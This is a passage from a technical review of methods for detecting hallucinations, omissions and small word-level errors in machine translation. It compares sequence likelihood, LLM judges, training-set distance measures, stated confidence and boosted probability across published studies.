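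The aligner has the practical advantage of scoring hallucinations and omissions separately. LaBSE's single similarity score is low for both, so it cannot be used to tell them apart. For individual words the aligner is weaker, with an average AUROC of 0.70 for hallucinated words and 0.71 for omitted ones, compared with 0.78 on each for source contribution. In August 2026, *Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints* extended alignment from sentences to documents and applied it to omissions and additions in output from the 2024 round of an annual translation competition.

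### Language models as judges

A general-purpose language model can also compare a source with its translation and decide whether the translation contains a hallucination. Benkirane and colleagues tested eight such models from 2024 or earlier on *HalOmi*. They chose prompts and thresholds on the German–English pair and evaluated the models on the other 16 directions. Their main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect yes-or-no answers and 0 for guessing.

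In high-resource directions, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters scored 0.63 and BLASER-QE scored 0.46. In low-resource directions, the best judge, Claude Sonnet, scored about the same as BLASER-QE. On the Spanish–Yoruba pair, Claude Opus scored 0.28 and BLASER-QE scored 0.11.

Ranking by severity gave the opposite result. BLASER-QE scored 0.81 over the 16 directions, while no language model exceeded 0.65. (The published rows for Claude Opus and Llama 3 are identical, so at least one is probably a copying error.) Each test favours one kind of detector. A judge that answers with one of four labels gives many translations the same rank, while BLASER-QE's continuous score can order nearly all of them. In the yes-or-no test, BLASER-QE needs a threshold, and one chosen on German–English may not suit Kashmiri. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* avoids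 thresholds by asking a model which of two outputs contains the hallucination.

The comparison did not include sequence log-probability. *HalOmi* was also public by then, so some of the judges may have been trained on its labels. Newer models may well do better, but these scores cannot show by how much.

In *M2PO*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) instead had Gemini 2.0 Flash estimate how much of the source's meaning each *HalOmi* translation preserves. Its estimates had correlations of 0.77 with the human hallucination labels and 0.72 with the omission labels, compared with 0.61 and 0.54 for the largest CometKiwi. CometKiwi was particularly weak on partial omissions. Without them, its correlation for omissions rose to 0.66. Some rise is expected, since removing the intermediate cases makes any ranking easier, and Gemini's correlation also rose, to 0.80.

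The same study found that average log-probability rises steadily with the amount of meaning preserved. The probabilities came from GemmaX2, a 9-billion-parameter translation model, but NLLB-200 had written the translations. The result therefore shows that a second model's likelihood can serve as an external detector, but it does not directly test the study's conclusion that a model's uncertainty reveals its own unfaithful translations. The trend does not contradict the poor results on omissions, because much of it may come from full hallucinations, which also preserve almost none of the source's meaning.

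### A Sinhala–English test with synthetic errors

*HalOmi* does not include Sinhala, a language of Sri Lanka with little parallel text. In *Fact over Fiction*, Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026) built a Sinhala–English test whose labelled errors are synthetic. They altered correct English translations by swapping names, changing numbers, replacing words with antonyms, exchanging subject and object, or having a model rewrite the sentence with a lot of randomness. They trained a token classifier to find the altered words. Many of the alterations, such as a changed number, are small errors rather than hallucinations by the definitions used here.

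On 3,017 test sentences, half of them altered, log-probability had an AUROC of 0.880, LaBSE 0.882 and the trained classifier 0.972. When the researchers tuned a weighted combination of the three, log-probability received a weight of zero.

These figures are weak evidence of how log-probability would perform on a system's own mistakes. The version of NLLB-200 that computed the scores had not translated the sentences from Sinhala, although it had produced the random rewrites from the English. The scores are also summed over tokens rather than averaged, so longer sentences score worse. The alterations are partly detectable from the English alone, since a classifier trained without the Sinhala source still reached 0.850. The full classifier does use the source, because it flagged only 4.5% of correct translations when they were paired with their own source, but all of them when they were paired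 with a different one. However, it was trained on the same kinds of alteration that appear in the test, which gives it an advantage over log-probability.

The researchers also ran the classifier on natural output from eight translation systems, each translating 1,485 sentences. It flagged between 51 and 433 translations per system. Its scores correlated only weakly with log-probability for the two NLLB models, at −0.10 and −0.13, and more strongly for the weaker systems, up to −0.44. The stronger models therefore often assigned high probability to translations that the classifier flagged. These could be hallucinations that likelihood misses, or false alarms by the classifier, which tends to flag valid synonyms. There are no human labels to show which explanation is correct.

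## Text unlike the training data: likelihood against distance from the training set

Users often give a translation model text unlike anything in its training data, such as a patient leaflet when the model was trained on news. Translations of such text are usually worse, so a useful detector should rate them as more likely to be wrong. Sequence log-probability often rates them as less likely to be wrong. Another kind of detector uses the text's distance from the training data instead of the model's confidence. It recognises unfamiliar text much better, but it is poor at identifying which individual translations are wrong.

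### Perplexity on nine kinds of text

Ren and colleagues trained an English–French Transformer on WMT15, the data released for a 2015 translation competition. They tested it on held-out sentences from the same data and on nine other collections: one of news articles, two of online discussions of news, and one each of legal texts, medical texts, the Koran, software text, film subtitles and Reddit comments. They measured how well perplexity distinguished each collection from the held-out sentences using AUROC, which here is the chance that a random sentence from the other collection gets a higher perplexity than a random held-out one.

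Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.657 on the Koran and 0.633 on Reddit comments, but only 0.343 on software text, 0.359 on subtitles and 0.363 on medical text. A value below 0.5 means that the model was usually more confident on the unfamiliar text.

The software translations were worse than those of the held-out sentences despite their lower perplexity, scoring 0.588 on the quality metric BLEURT compared with 0.674. A perplexity threshold chosen on familiar text would therefore probably flag a smaller share of the software translations, even though more of them are bad. Perplexity may be low partly because software messages and medical leaflets contain many fixed phrases, and names that stay the same in French, which make the output easy to predict.

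The researchers saw the same problem in a model that summarises news. They trained it on BBC articles, but its perplexity tended to be lower on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail than on BBC articles (AUROC 0.424). For some of the CNN and Daily Mail articles, its whole summary was "All images are copyrighted."

### Why an unrelated sentence keeps its probability

The German–English model that Wang and Sennrich trained on medical text made similar mistakes. Given a Koran verse that tells the reader not to listen to those who deny the truth, it wrote "Do not drive or use machines." The first two words follow the source, but the rest reads like a warning from a medicine leaflet.

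Wang and Sennrich attribute such output partly to exposure bias, a mismatch between how a model is trained and how it is used. During training, the model predicts each token from the preceding tokens of a human translation, but in use it has only the tokens it generated itself. A model trained this way can learn to rely too heavily on the words already written, which would explain why random medical sentences became about as probable as correct translations after the first few tokens.

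To test this explanation, they trained the model further with minimum risk training, which uses the model's own output. For each source *x*, the model generates four random translations, and training reduces their expected error:

$$\text{risk} = \sum_{\tilde{y} \in S(x)} \tilde{P}(\tilde{y} \mid x)\,\Delta(\tilde{y}, y)$$

Here *S(x)* is the set of four translations, *P̃* is the model's probability for each, rescaled so that the four sum to 1, and *y* is the human translation. The error *Δ* is 1 minus a smoothed version of BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences two translations share.

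Human judges found that minimum risk training reduced the share of hallucinations on unfamiliar text from 35% to 29% in one version of the model and from 33% to 26% in another, while BLEU on medical text hardly changed. This reduction of about a fifth supports the view that exposure bias is only part of the cause. The experiment doesn't completely isolate exposure bias, because minimum risk training also directly rewards overlap with the human translation.

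The additional training also widened the gap in probability between correct translations and random sentences at later steps. This wider gap should make hallucinations easier to detect from sequence log-probability, though Wang and Sennrich did not test this.

They also varied the width of the beam search. With a beam of 1, which takes the most probable token at each step, 27% to 28% of the original models' translations of unfamiliar text were hallucinations. This rose to 33% to 35% with a beam of 4, and to 37% to 39% with a beam of 50, which keeps more improbable openings under consideration. The judges rated only 200 to 500 translations per setting, so the difference between beams of 4 and 50 could be due to chance. Searching more widely for probable translations did not reduce hallucinations and probably increased them.

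### Measuring distance from the training data

Since the model's confidence can stay high on unfamiliar text, Ren and colleagues measured unfamiliarity from the encoder's internal vectors instead. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the encoder on the source sentence and average the vectors of its last layer over all tokens. The result, *z*, is a list of 512 numbers.
2. Do the same for 100,000 training sentences and fit a Gaussian distribution to the results. This gives a mean *μ* and a covariance matrix *Σ*, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together.
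3. Compute the Mahalanobis distance of the new sentence from the training sentences.
4. Fit a second Gaussian, with mean *μ₀* and covariance *Σ₀*, to 100,000 sentences from ParaCrawl, a broad collection of web text. Subtract the distance to this background from the distance to the training data.

$$\text{MD}(z) = (z-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu) \qquad\qquad \text{RMD}(z) = \text{MD}(z) - \text{MD}_0(z)$$

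The factor *Σ⁻¹* gives less weight to deviations in directions where the training sentences vary a lot. MD₀ is the same formula with the background's mean and covariance. A positive relative distance (RMD) suggests that the sentence resembles general web text more than the training data.

An invented example shows why the subtraction helps. Suppose *z* has only two numbers, one that depends on sentence length and one that depends on topic, each with a variance of 1. The training data is centred on (0, 0) and the background on (0, 2). A news sentence of very unusual length sits at (3, 0), and a software sentence of normal length at (0, 2). Their plain distances are 9 and 4, so the news sentence looks less familiar. Their distances to the background are 13 and 0, so their relative distances are −4 and 4, which makes the software sentence look less familiar. The subtraction cancels the effect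 of the unusual length, which is as far from normal in the background as in the training data, and leaves the effect of topic, which differs between the two.

The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing each collection from held-out text, and the average translation quality. It leaves out the second set of news discussions, whose results were almost identical to those of the first.

| Collection | Perplexity | Distance | Relative distance | Quality (BLEURT) |
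|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.392 | 0.511 | 0.389 | 0.781 |
| News articles | 0.570 | 0.534 | 0.798 | 0.731 |
| News discussions | 0.494 | 0.670 | 0.863 | 0.671 |
| Medicine | 0.363 | 0.704 | 0.840 | 0.643 |
| Software | 0.343 | 0.828 | 0.959 | 0.588 |
| Reddit comments | 0.633 | 0.668 | 0.943 | 0.565 |
| Subtitles | 0.359 | 0.900 | 0.969 | 0.552 |
| Koran | 0.657 | 0.737 | 0.957 | 0.491 |

Relative distance distinguishes every collection from the held-out text except law, where its AUROC of 0.389 means that legal sentences tended to score as more familiar than the held-out ones. Ren and colleagues counted how many of each collection's distinct words also occurred in a sample of the training data. Law had the highest share, 48.8%, compared with 45.4% for the held-out text. When they also counted sequences of two to four words, law came second only to the held-out text. They concluded that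 the legal texts are close to the training data on the surface. The model also translated law better than any other collection, so the low AUROC arguably reflects a mistaken assumption that legal text would be unfamiliar, rather than a fault in the measure.

The choice of background made little difference. With sentences from C4, another large web collection, the AUROC was 0.924 for software and 0.954 for the Koran. Using the decoder's vectors to compute the distance, and so measuring the translation instead of the source, also gave similar results.

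A simpler alternative is to train a logistic regression classifier to tell the training sentences' vectors from the background's. It scored 0.963 on the Koran, 0.928 on software and 0.485 on law. The two methods are closely related. If both Gaussians had the same covariance *Σ*, the squared terms would cancel:

$$\text{RMD}(z) = 2(\mu_0-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}z + \text{constant}$$

This is a weighted sum of the entries of *z*, as in logistic regression. Relative distance is more flexible because it allows the two covariances to differ.

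### Ranking translations by quality

Recognising unfamiliar text is useful mainly if it helps determine which translations a system shows. In what Ren and colleagues call selective generation, the system outputs a translation when its predicted quality is good and abstains otherwise.

They used Kendall's tau to measure how closely each score's ranking of translations matched BLEURT's. Tau is the share of pairs that a score orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. A tau of 0.3 means about 65% of pairs are in the right order. To combine perplexity with relative distance, they converted each score to a percentile rank and added the two.

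| Text | Perplexity | Relative distance | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out training text | 0.309 | 0.147 | 0.321 |
| Law | 0.389 | 0.197 | 0.382 |
| Medicine | 0.224 | 0.013 | 0.230 |
| Software | 0.225 | −0.060 | 0.154 |
| Reddit comments | 0.341 | 0.083 | 0.354 |
| Subtitles | 0.227 | 0.098 | 0.261 |
| Koran | 0.222 | −0.071 | 0.161 |
| All collections merged | 0.286 | 0.195 | 0.361 |

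Perplexity ranks translations less well on most of the unfamiliar collections than on held-out text, but it still works on all of them. Relative distance is close to useless within any one collection because it depends only on the source, so a good and a bad translation of the same sentence get the same score.

Distance helps when the collections are merged because it indicates which collection a sentence comes from, and collections differ in average quality. The combined score removed sentences from the Koran, the subtitles and Reddit first, and sentences from law and the held-out text last. The combination is therefore better than perplexity for a system that receives many kinds of text, but adding distance makes the ranking worse for a system that translates only software or only the Koran.

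The researchers also gradually removed the translations with the worst scores and tracked the average quality of the rest. The area under this curve was 0.627 for perplexity, 0.623 for relative distance and 0.647 for the combination. A version of the external quality estimator COMET that needs no human translation reached 0.644, so the combination did as well without needing a second model. Distance gave better results than perplexity only after about 65% of the translations had been removed, and few services would reject that many.

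All these figures depend on the mixture of collections in the test set. More Koran verses, for example, would make distance look more useful. BLEURT is an automatic metric, and its scores may not be fully comparable between kinds of text.

### Rejecting unfamiliar text can reject good translations

In *Rainproof*, Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022) measured what happens when a system refuses unfamiliar input. They used publicly available translation models, with short everyday sentences as the familiar text. They tested unfamiliar subjects by giving Spanish and German models news, parliamentary debates and medical text, and unfamiliar languages by giving models a close relative of their training language, such as Catalan instead of Spanish. They set each detector's threshold to keep at least 80% of the familiar sentences.

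The table shows the share of unfamiliar sentences that each filter removed and the BLEU score, from 0 to 100, of the translations that remained.

| Filter | Unfamiliar text removed | BLEU, unfamiliar text kept | BLEU, all text kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New subjects** | | | |
| None | 0% | 43.3 | 46.2 |
| Likelihood | 24.2% | 47.5 | 50.9 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 62.7% | 43.1 | 45.4 |
| **New languages** | | | |
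| None | 0% | 18.3 | 50.1 |
| Likelihood | 64.6% | 22.4 | 59.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 60.1% | 20.6 | 55.3 |

On new subjects, filtering by distance from the training set removed more than twice as much unfamiliar text as filtering by likelihood, but it didn't improve the quality of the remaining translations. The model translated these subjects nearly as well as familiar text, so the distance filter mostly rejected acceptable translations. Filtering by likelihood removed less text and raised quality by more than four points.

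Translations from new languages were bad. For example, the Spanish model copied one Catalan sentence into its English output. Both filters helped with these languages. Filtering by distance therefore helps when unfamiliar text usually leads to bad translations, and does harm otherwise.

The comparison is slightly biased towards likelihood, because Darrin and colleagues trained the models further on development data before computing likelihood. They also warn that filtering by likelihood can reject unfamiliar sentences that the model translates well. In their data, higher likelihood on unfamiliar text correlated with lower quality as measured by BERTScore, but not by BLEU or COMET.

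Their own detector measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary at each step, not just the probability of the chosen token. It was the best of the three at recognising new languages, with an AUROC of 0.95 compared with 0.92 for distance and 0.78 for likelihood. As a filter, it removed 83% of the sentences in new languages and raised the BLEU of the rest to 33.6. On new subjects, it improved quality less than likelihood did.

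### Word overlap and nearest neighbours

Unfamiliarity can also be measured from the training text itself, without any internal vectors. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Glass-Box Features*, tested two such measures. The first is the proportion of a source's word sequences that occur in the training data:

$$\text{coverage}_N = \frac{\text{number of the source's } N\text{-word sequences found in the training data}}{T-N+1}$$

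where *T* is the length of the source. A ten-word sentence contains nine two-word sequences, so if six of them occur in the training data, its two-word coverage is 0.67. The second measure finds the training sentences that need the fewest edits to turn into the new one, and averages their similarity to it. The researchers used between 1 and 30 of these nearest neighbours and applied the measure to both the source and the translation.

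They compared the measures with human quality ratings in six language pairs. Correlations for single-word coverage ranged from 0.08 (English–German) to 0.46 (Romanian–English). Used alone, average log-probability was a better guide to quality in every pair, with correlations from 0.21 to 0.65.

The result changed when Wang and colleagues added each measure to a trained quality estimator built on XLM-R, a multilingual language model. Its correlation with human ratings rose by about 0.016 on average with coverage, 0.016 with likelihood and 0.017 with nearest neighbours. They suggest that a feature can be strong alone but add little because the language model already captures much of the same information. The gains also varied between language pairs. Coverage raised the correlation from 0.749 to 0.786 for Nepali–English but slightly lowered it for English–German, where nearest neighbours raised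 it from 0.442 to 0.463. These are development-set results, and differences this small may not be reliable.

Measuring how similar a translation is to the training data would miss hallucinations that are stock sentences, because the training data contains many sentences like them. Measuring the similarity of the source sentence instead doesn't have this problem, but like encoder distance, it cannot tell a good translation of a sentence from a bad one.

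### Distance in large language models

Distance from the training set is harder to measure for general-purpose language models because their training data is enormous and usually secret. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, fitted the distances to 1,000 examples from each translation dataset instead. They tested Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B on French–English and German–English news.

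Their measure is the prediction–rejection ratio. It compares the gain in quality from rejecting the most suspicious translations with the gain from rejecting the truly worst ones, so 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than rejecting at random, and a negative value is worse than random. With COMET as the measure of quality, the results were:

| Score | Stable LM, French | Stable LM, German | Mistral, French | Mistral, German |
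|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.00 | 0.06 | −0.05 | 0.04 |
| Relative distance | 0.03 | 0.08 | −0.02 | 0.00 |

A hybrid of distance and probability scored almost the same as perplexity, so distance added almost nothing. An earlier study with the same software, *LM-Polygraph* (2023), was slightly more favourable to distance. Relative distance reached 0.30 on French–English by one quality metric, but perplexity reached 0.41.

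These results are consistent with those of Ren and colleagues, who also found that distance is of little use for ranking translations within a single kind of text. Vashurin and colleagues tested news against news, so there was no change of subject to detect. The small reference set may also have made distance less reliable, because these models' internal vectors have several thousand entries, and 1,000 examples are too few to estimate how all the entries vary together.

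Darrin and colleagues tested unfamiliar input on BLOOMZ, a language model not specifically trained on German. Mahalanobis distance distinguished German sources from those in languages it was specifically trained on with an AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.54 for likelihood. This is much weaker than the results for dedicated translation models, perhaps because BLOOMZ was trained on web text, which contains some of almost everything.

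*Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) proposes improving the distance measure by computing it for each token. The method fits the Gaussian only to tokens from a model's good answers, much as the attention detector compares a translation with good ones. It averages the distances over the answer at every layer, then trains a linear regression on these averages and the answer's probability. On question answering and summarisation with two models of 8 and 9 billion parameters, it matched or beat the best existing methods. However, it needs answers with quality scores to learn from, so it loses one of the main advantages of likelihood, which needs no such data.

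They did not test translation. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compares 46 measures of uncertainty, including Mahalanobis distances, on four tasks, but translation is not one of them either. The link between uncertainty and hallucination was often weak, and the ranking of the measures changed substantially from one task or model to another. Token-level distance may therefore work well on questions and summaries but fail on translations.

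## Small errors marked word by word

When a good system translates familiar text, most of its errors are small, such as a wrong day, a clumsy verb or a mistranslated name. Sequence log-probability detects these much less well than it detects hallucinations, and on the labelled German–English data, lesser errors received scores similar to those of correct translations. One wrong word hardly changes a sentence's average log-probability, so studies from 2025 and 2026 examined each token's probability separately, using translations in which people had marked the wrong words. Token probability identified these words only slightly better than guessing.

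### Likelihood and human ratings of whole sentences

The main early test used whole sentences. In *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation*, Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020) translated 10,000 Wikipedia sentences in each of six language pairs, and professional translators rated every translation from 0 to 100. The researchers compared these ratings with several of the translation models' internal scores on 1,000 test sentences per pair.

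One of these scores is entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability at each step:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p_v \log_2 p_v$$

Here *p_v* is the probability of token *v*, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Entropy is 0 if one token has all the probability and 1 bit if two tokens have half each. Another score is the average log-probability the model gives the finished translation over 30 runs with dropout on. For comparison, the researchers trained quality estimators on 7,000 rated translations per language pair. The table gives correlations with the human ratings, including the better estimator's.

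| Language pair | Average rating | Sequence log-probability | Entropy | Average with dropout | Trained estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nepali–English | 37.7 | 0.482 | 0.528 | 0.558 | 0.546 |
| Sinhala–English | 51.4 | 0.399 | 0.457 | 0.460 | 0.473 |
| Estonian–English | 64.4 | 0.486 | 0.421 | 0.642 | 0.635 |
| English–Chinese | 67.0 | 0.257 | 0.251 | 0.321 | 0.371 |
| Romanian–English | 68.8 | 0.647 | 0.613 | 0.693 | 0.763 |
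| English–German | 84.8 | 0.208 | 0.147 | 0.259 | 0.273 |

Averaging over dropout improved on the plain score for every language pair and roughly matched the trained estimator for four of them. All the scores did worst on English–German, the pair with the best translations. Half of those translations were rated between 81 and 93, on a scale where 70 to 90 means the translation closely preserves the meaning. The scores therefore had to rank sentences that differed mainly in small errors. Any correlation falls when quality varies so little, which is why the trained estimator did badly too.

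Two Estonian–English translations had almost the same average token log-probability (−0.50 and −0.48), but their human ratings were 62 and 1. In the worse translation, the model assigned very high probability to common function words and low probability to the words that carried the meaning. The standard deviation of the token log-probabilities measures this unevenness. It correlated better with human ratings than the average did for English–German (0.264) and English–Chinese (0.301), but not for the Estonian or Romanian pairs.

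### Finding the wrong words

Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026), in *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, tested whether token probabilities can locate errors in translations by large language models. Two open models, Aya 23 (35 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (70 billion), had translated English into Chinese, Czech, Hindi, Japanese and Russian for the 2024 round of WMT, the annual translation competition. Annotators had marked the errors in 634 translations per model and language. The researchers used 100 of these to set thresholds and the other 534 for testing.

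They compared token probability and entropy with confidence that the model states in words. In a separate prompt, they showed the model the source and the translation without mentioning that the translation was its own. They tried five versions of the question:

1. List every passage that might be wrong.
2. Give each word a confidence from 0 to 1.
3. Give each word one of six labels, from "very uncertain" to "very certain".
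4. Give each token a confidence from 0 to 1.
5. Give each token one of the six labels.

The main measure was F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, for finding wrong tokens. The table gives averages over the five languages, along with the calibration error (lower is better).

| Method | F1, Aya 23 | F1, Llama 3 | Calibration error, Aya 23 | Calibration error, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
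| Guessing | 0.04 | 0.06 | – | – |
| Token probability | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Entropy | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| List of passages | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Number for each word | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Label for each word | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Number for each token | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Label for each token | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

Every method beat guessing, but none was good enough to rely on. AUROC was about 0.6 for both internal scores. If 50 of 1,000 tokens are wrong, a detector that flags 150 tokens and is right about 12 has a precision of 8%, a recall of 24% and an F1 of 0.12. Choosing the best possible threshold on the test data itself raised the F1 of token probability only to 0.13 for Aya 23 and 0.14 for Llama 3, so badly chosen thresholds were not the main problem.

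Stated confidence did about as well as the internal scores for Aya 23 and somewhat better for Llama 3. The best wording of the question depended on the model. Labelling each word gave the best result for Llama 3 and the worst for Aya 23. Asking about every word took an average of nearly 7,000 prompt tokens for an English–Czech translation, compared with about 130 for the list, while token probabilities required no extra prompts.

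### Calibration and stated confidence

A score is well calibrated if it matches the actual chance of being right, so that 80% of the tokens with confidence 0.8 are correct. To measure the calibration error, Marashian and colleagues sorted the tokens into ten groups by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its share of correct tokens:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{n_i}{N}\,\left|\text{share correct}_i - \text{average confidence}_i\right|$$

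Here *n_i* is the number of tokens in group *i* and *N* is the total. Entropy, rescaled from 0 to 1, had the lowest error for both models. With every method the researchers used, Llama 3's confidence was too low wherever it did not match its accuracy.

A well-calibrated score can still be a poor detector. If 95% of tokens are correct, a score of 0.95 for every token is perfectly calibrated but finds no errors. This is how entropy can have a calibration error of 0.05 but an F1 of only 0.13.

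Internal and stated confidence were at most weakly related. Their highest average rank correlation was 0.17, and for some methods it was slightly negative. In one example, a model translated the mock-archaic "Plougheth mine feeldes" into Russian as "My fields are being irrigated". When asked for its confidence, the model rated the three correct tokens, which mean "my fields", as very certain and the other four, which make up the wrong verb, as very uncertain. Its token probabilities were much less useful for locating the error. The first token of the sentence was correct but had a probability of 0.086, while the first token of the wrong verb had 0.174 and the other three had about 0.9.

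This example also suggests a reason for the low scores. Once a model has written the first piece of a wrong word, the remaining pieces are easy to predict, but annotators mark the whole word. In words where token probability flagged at least one token, it flagged only 29% of the tokens for Aya 23 and 40% for Llama 3. Giving each word the lowest probability among its tokens, as Dale and colleagues did for *HalOmi*, should recover some of the missed pieces. It would not help with the example's correct first word, which has an even lower probability than the error.

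### Valid wordings compete for probability

A correct word can have a low probability because other words would have been correct too. Dinh and Niehues (2026), in *Sigmoid Head for Quality Estimation under Language Ambiguity*, explain this with the German sentence *Ich werde anfangen*, which means both "I will begin" and "I will start". Suppose that a share *q* of the translators in the training data wrote "begin" and the others wrote "start". If the model gives "begin" a probability of *p* and "start" the rest, its average loss is

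$$-q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest when *p* = *q*. If the translators were evenly divided, a perfectly trained model gives each word 0.5. The low probability reflects a choice between two good words, and more training will not remove it.

An invented example shows how this misleads a detector. After "I will", a model gives "begin" 0.50, "start" 0.45 and fifty other tokens 0.001 each. When translating *Dienstag* (Tuesday) in another sentence, it gives "Thursday" 0.60, "Tuesday" 0.35 and fifty other tokens 0.001 each. The model writes "begin", which is correct, and "Thursday", which is wrong. Any probability threshold that flags "Thursday" also flags "begin". Entropy doesn't separate them either, because it is about 1.5 bits in both cases. Both scores measure how uncertain the model is about which word to use, not whether the alternatives mean the same thing.

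Real translations behave the same way. Dinh and Niehues found that the model Tower gave "Brief" a probability of 0.19 in the correct translation "Brief note on the press", because "Short" had 0.40 and "A" had 0.34. In "persistent odor", also a correct translation, "odor" had only 0.03 because "smell" had 0.51.

The reverse problem occurs when the model gives a wrong word a higher probability than the right one. For the German product review *Schnelle Lieferung und gute Verarbeitung*, Tower gave "workmanship" a probability of 0.30 and "processing" 0.57. The paper counts both as valid, but *Verarbeitung* in a review normally refers to how well something is made, so "good processing" would arguably be a small error.

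Dinh and Niehues (2025), in *Are Generative Models Underconfident?*, checked how common competing wordings are by having the speech model Whisper transcribe speech and translate speech into English. Most of the words it chose had probabilities close to 1 in transcription, but the probabilities were much more spread out in translation. Human annotators looked at the most probable tokens and usually found only one valid option at each step of a transcription, but more than one at each step of a translation.

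### Disagreement about which words are wrong

Human labels add another difficulty because people often disagree about small errors. *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) studied three sets of translations. In the first two, professional editors had corrected the output of two dedicated translation models, mBART-50 and the 3.3-billion-parameter NLLB-200, and every changed word counted as an error. In the third, annotators had marked passages in Aya 23's WMT output as errors.

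The table gives average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall. Random guessing would score the share of tokens that people marked as errors. That share differs between columns, so scores cannot be compared across them.

| Score | mBART-50, six languages | Aya 23, six directions | NLLB-200, Italian and Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Token probability | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
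| Entropy | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Variation under dropout | 0.47 | – | 0.26 |
| xCOMET-XXL, marked words | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| xCOMET-XXL, error probability | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Another human editor | – | – | 0.28 |

The best internal score, where it was available, was the variance of a token's log-probability over ten runs with dropout switched on. It did better than plain probability in both dedicated translation models, but it was unavailable for Aya 23, which has no dropout layers. Attention entropy was hardly better than guessing.

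As context for these weak results, the last row shows how well one editor's changes predict another's. Six editors corrected the same NLLB-200 translations in each language, and the average precision was only 0.28. This measure puts editors at a slight disadvantage, because they either change a word or leave it and so cannot rank words by doubt. Their F1 was 0.41, compared with 0.32 for token probability at its best threshold. Editors still disagree so much that no detector could score close to 1 against a single editor's labels.

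Editors disagree partly about how much to correct. The Italian editors changed between 6% and 22% of the tokens, and the Dutch editors between 7% and 34%. In one English sentence, people "jump through extra hoops" to install Google Maps, which the model translated literally as having to make an extra jump. The editors replaced this in at least five ways, some changing one noun and others rewriting the whole phrase, so they marked different words as wrong. When Sarti and colleagues counted how many editors had changed each token, the scores correlated better with the counts as more editors were included. The correlation improved most steeply for variation under dropout. Words the model is uncertain about therefore tend to be ones on which editors disagree.

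Labels may also miss many real errors. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (October 2026) introduces a more thorough annotation procedure with highly skilled translators and reports that WMT's own annotations covered only 21% of the errors found this way, while the new annotations covered 90% of WMT's. If the labels for Aya 23 and Llama 3 are similarly incomplete, some of the detectors' apparent false alarms are real errors, and the detectors' true precision is higher than the published figures.

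### No results by severity

The WMT annotators graded each error as minor or major, but Marashian and colleagues merged the two grades, as did Sarti and colleagues. Their results therefore cannot show whether likelihood detects major errors better than minor ones, or which detector is best for major errors. Most of the errors in their averages were probably minor. *Is Human Annotation Necessary?* (2026) counted 0.58 major errors for every minor one in human labels on 2024 WMT data, so about 37% of the marked errors were major.

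Separating errors by severity would help, but the severity grades are uncertain. *Beyond Prompts* (2026), a study of language models as translation evaluators, found that both people and models often detected major errors but rated them as much less serious.

### Boosted probability

If valid wordings divide the probability between them, one remedy is to add it back together. In boosted probability, the method Dinh and Niehues proposed in 2025, the system first looks for a group of leading candidates at each step. It sorts the token probabilities from highest to lowest and looks for large drops between neighbours. A drop counts as large if

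$$p_{(i)} - p_{(i+1)} > \max(0.3\,p_{(i)},\ 0.005)$$

where *p_(i)* is the *i*-th highest probability. The drop must therefore exceed both 30% of the higher probability and 0.005. The second condition excludes meaningless drops among very improbable tokens. All tokens above the last large drop are "dominant". If the chosen token is dominant, its score is the total probability of the dominant group, and otherwise it keeps its own probability. The sentence score is the average over tokens.

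In the invented example, the drop from "begin" (0.50) to "start" (0.45) is too small to count, but the drop from "start" to the next token (0.001) is large. Both words are therefore dominant, so "begin" now scores 0.95 and no longer looks doubtful. But "Thursday" (0.60) and "Tuesday" (0.35) are also both dominant, so the wrong day scores 0.95 too. Boosting removes false alarms on synonyms, but it also hides errors when the wrong word and the right word are both dominant.

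Boosting did more good than harm on average. Dinh and Niehues tested three translation models on English–German and Chinese–English text. They measured quality with a version of xCOMET that uses a human translation as a reference. The average correlation with this measure was 0.41 for boosted probability, 0.26 for entropy and 0.15 for raw probability. Across all sixteen tests, which included speech translation, summaries and question answering, boosting raised the average correlation from 0.092 to 0.286.

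The comparison with raw probability may overstate the benefit. That baseline appears to be the probability of the whole sentence, which falls with every additional token, so some of the gain may come from averaging. The advantage over entropy, a stronger baseline, varied a lot. For Chinese–English, it was 0.606 with the model DeltaLM but only 0.008 with Tower.

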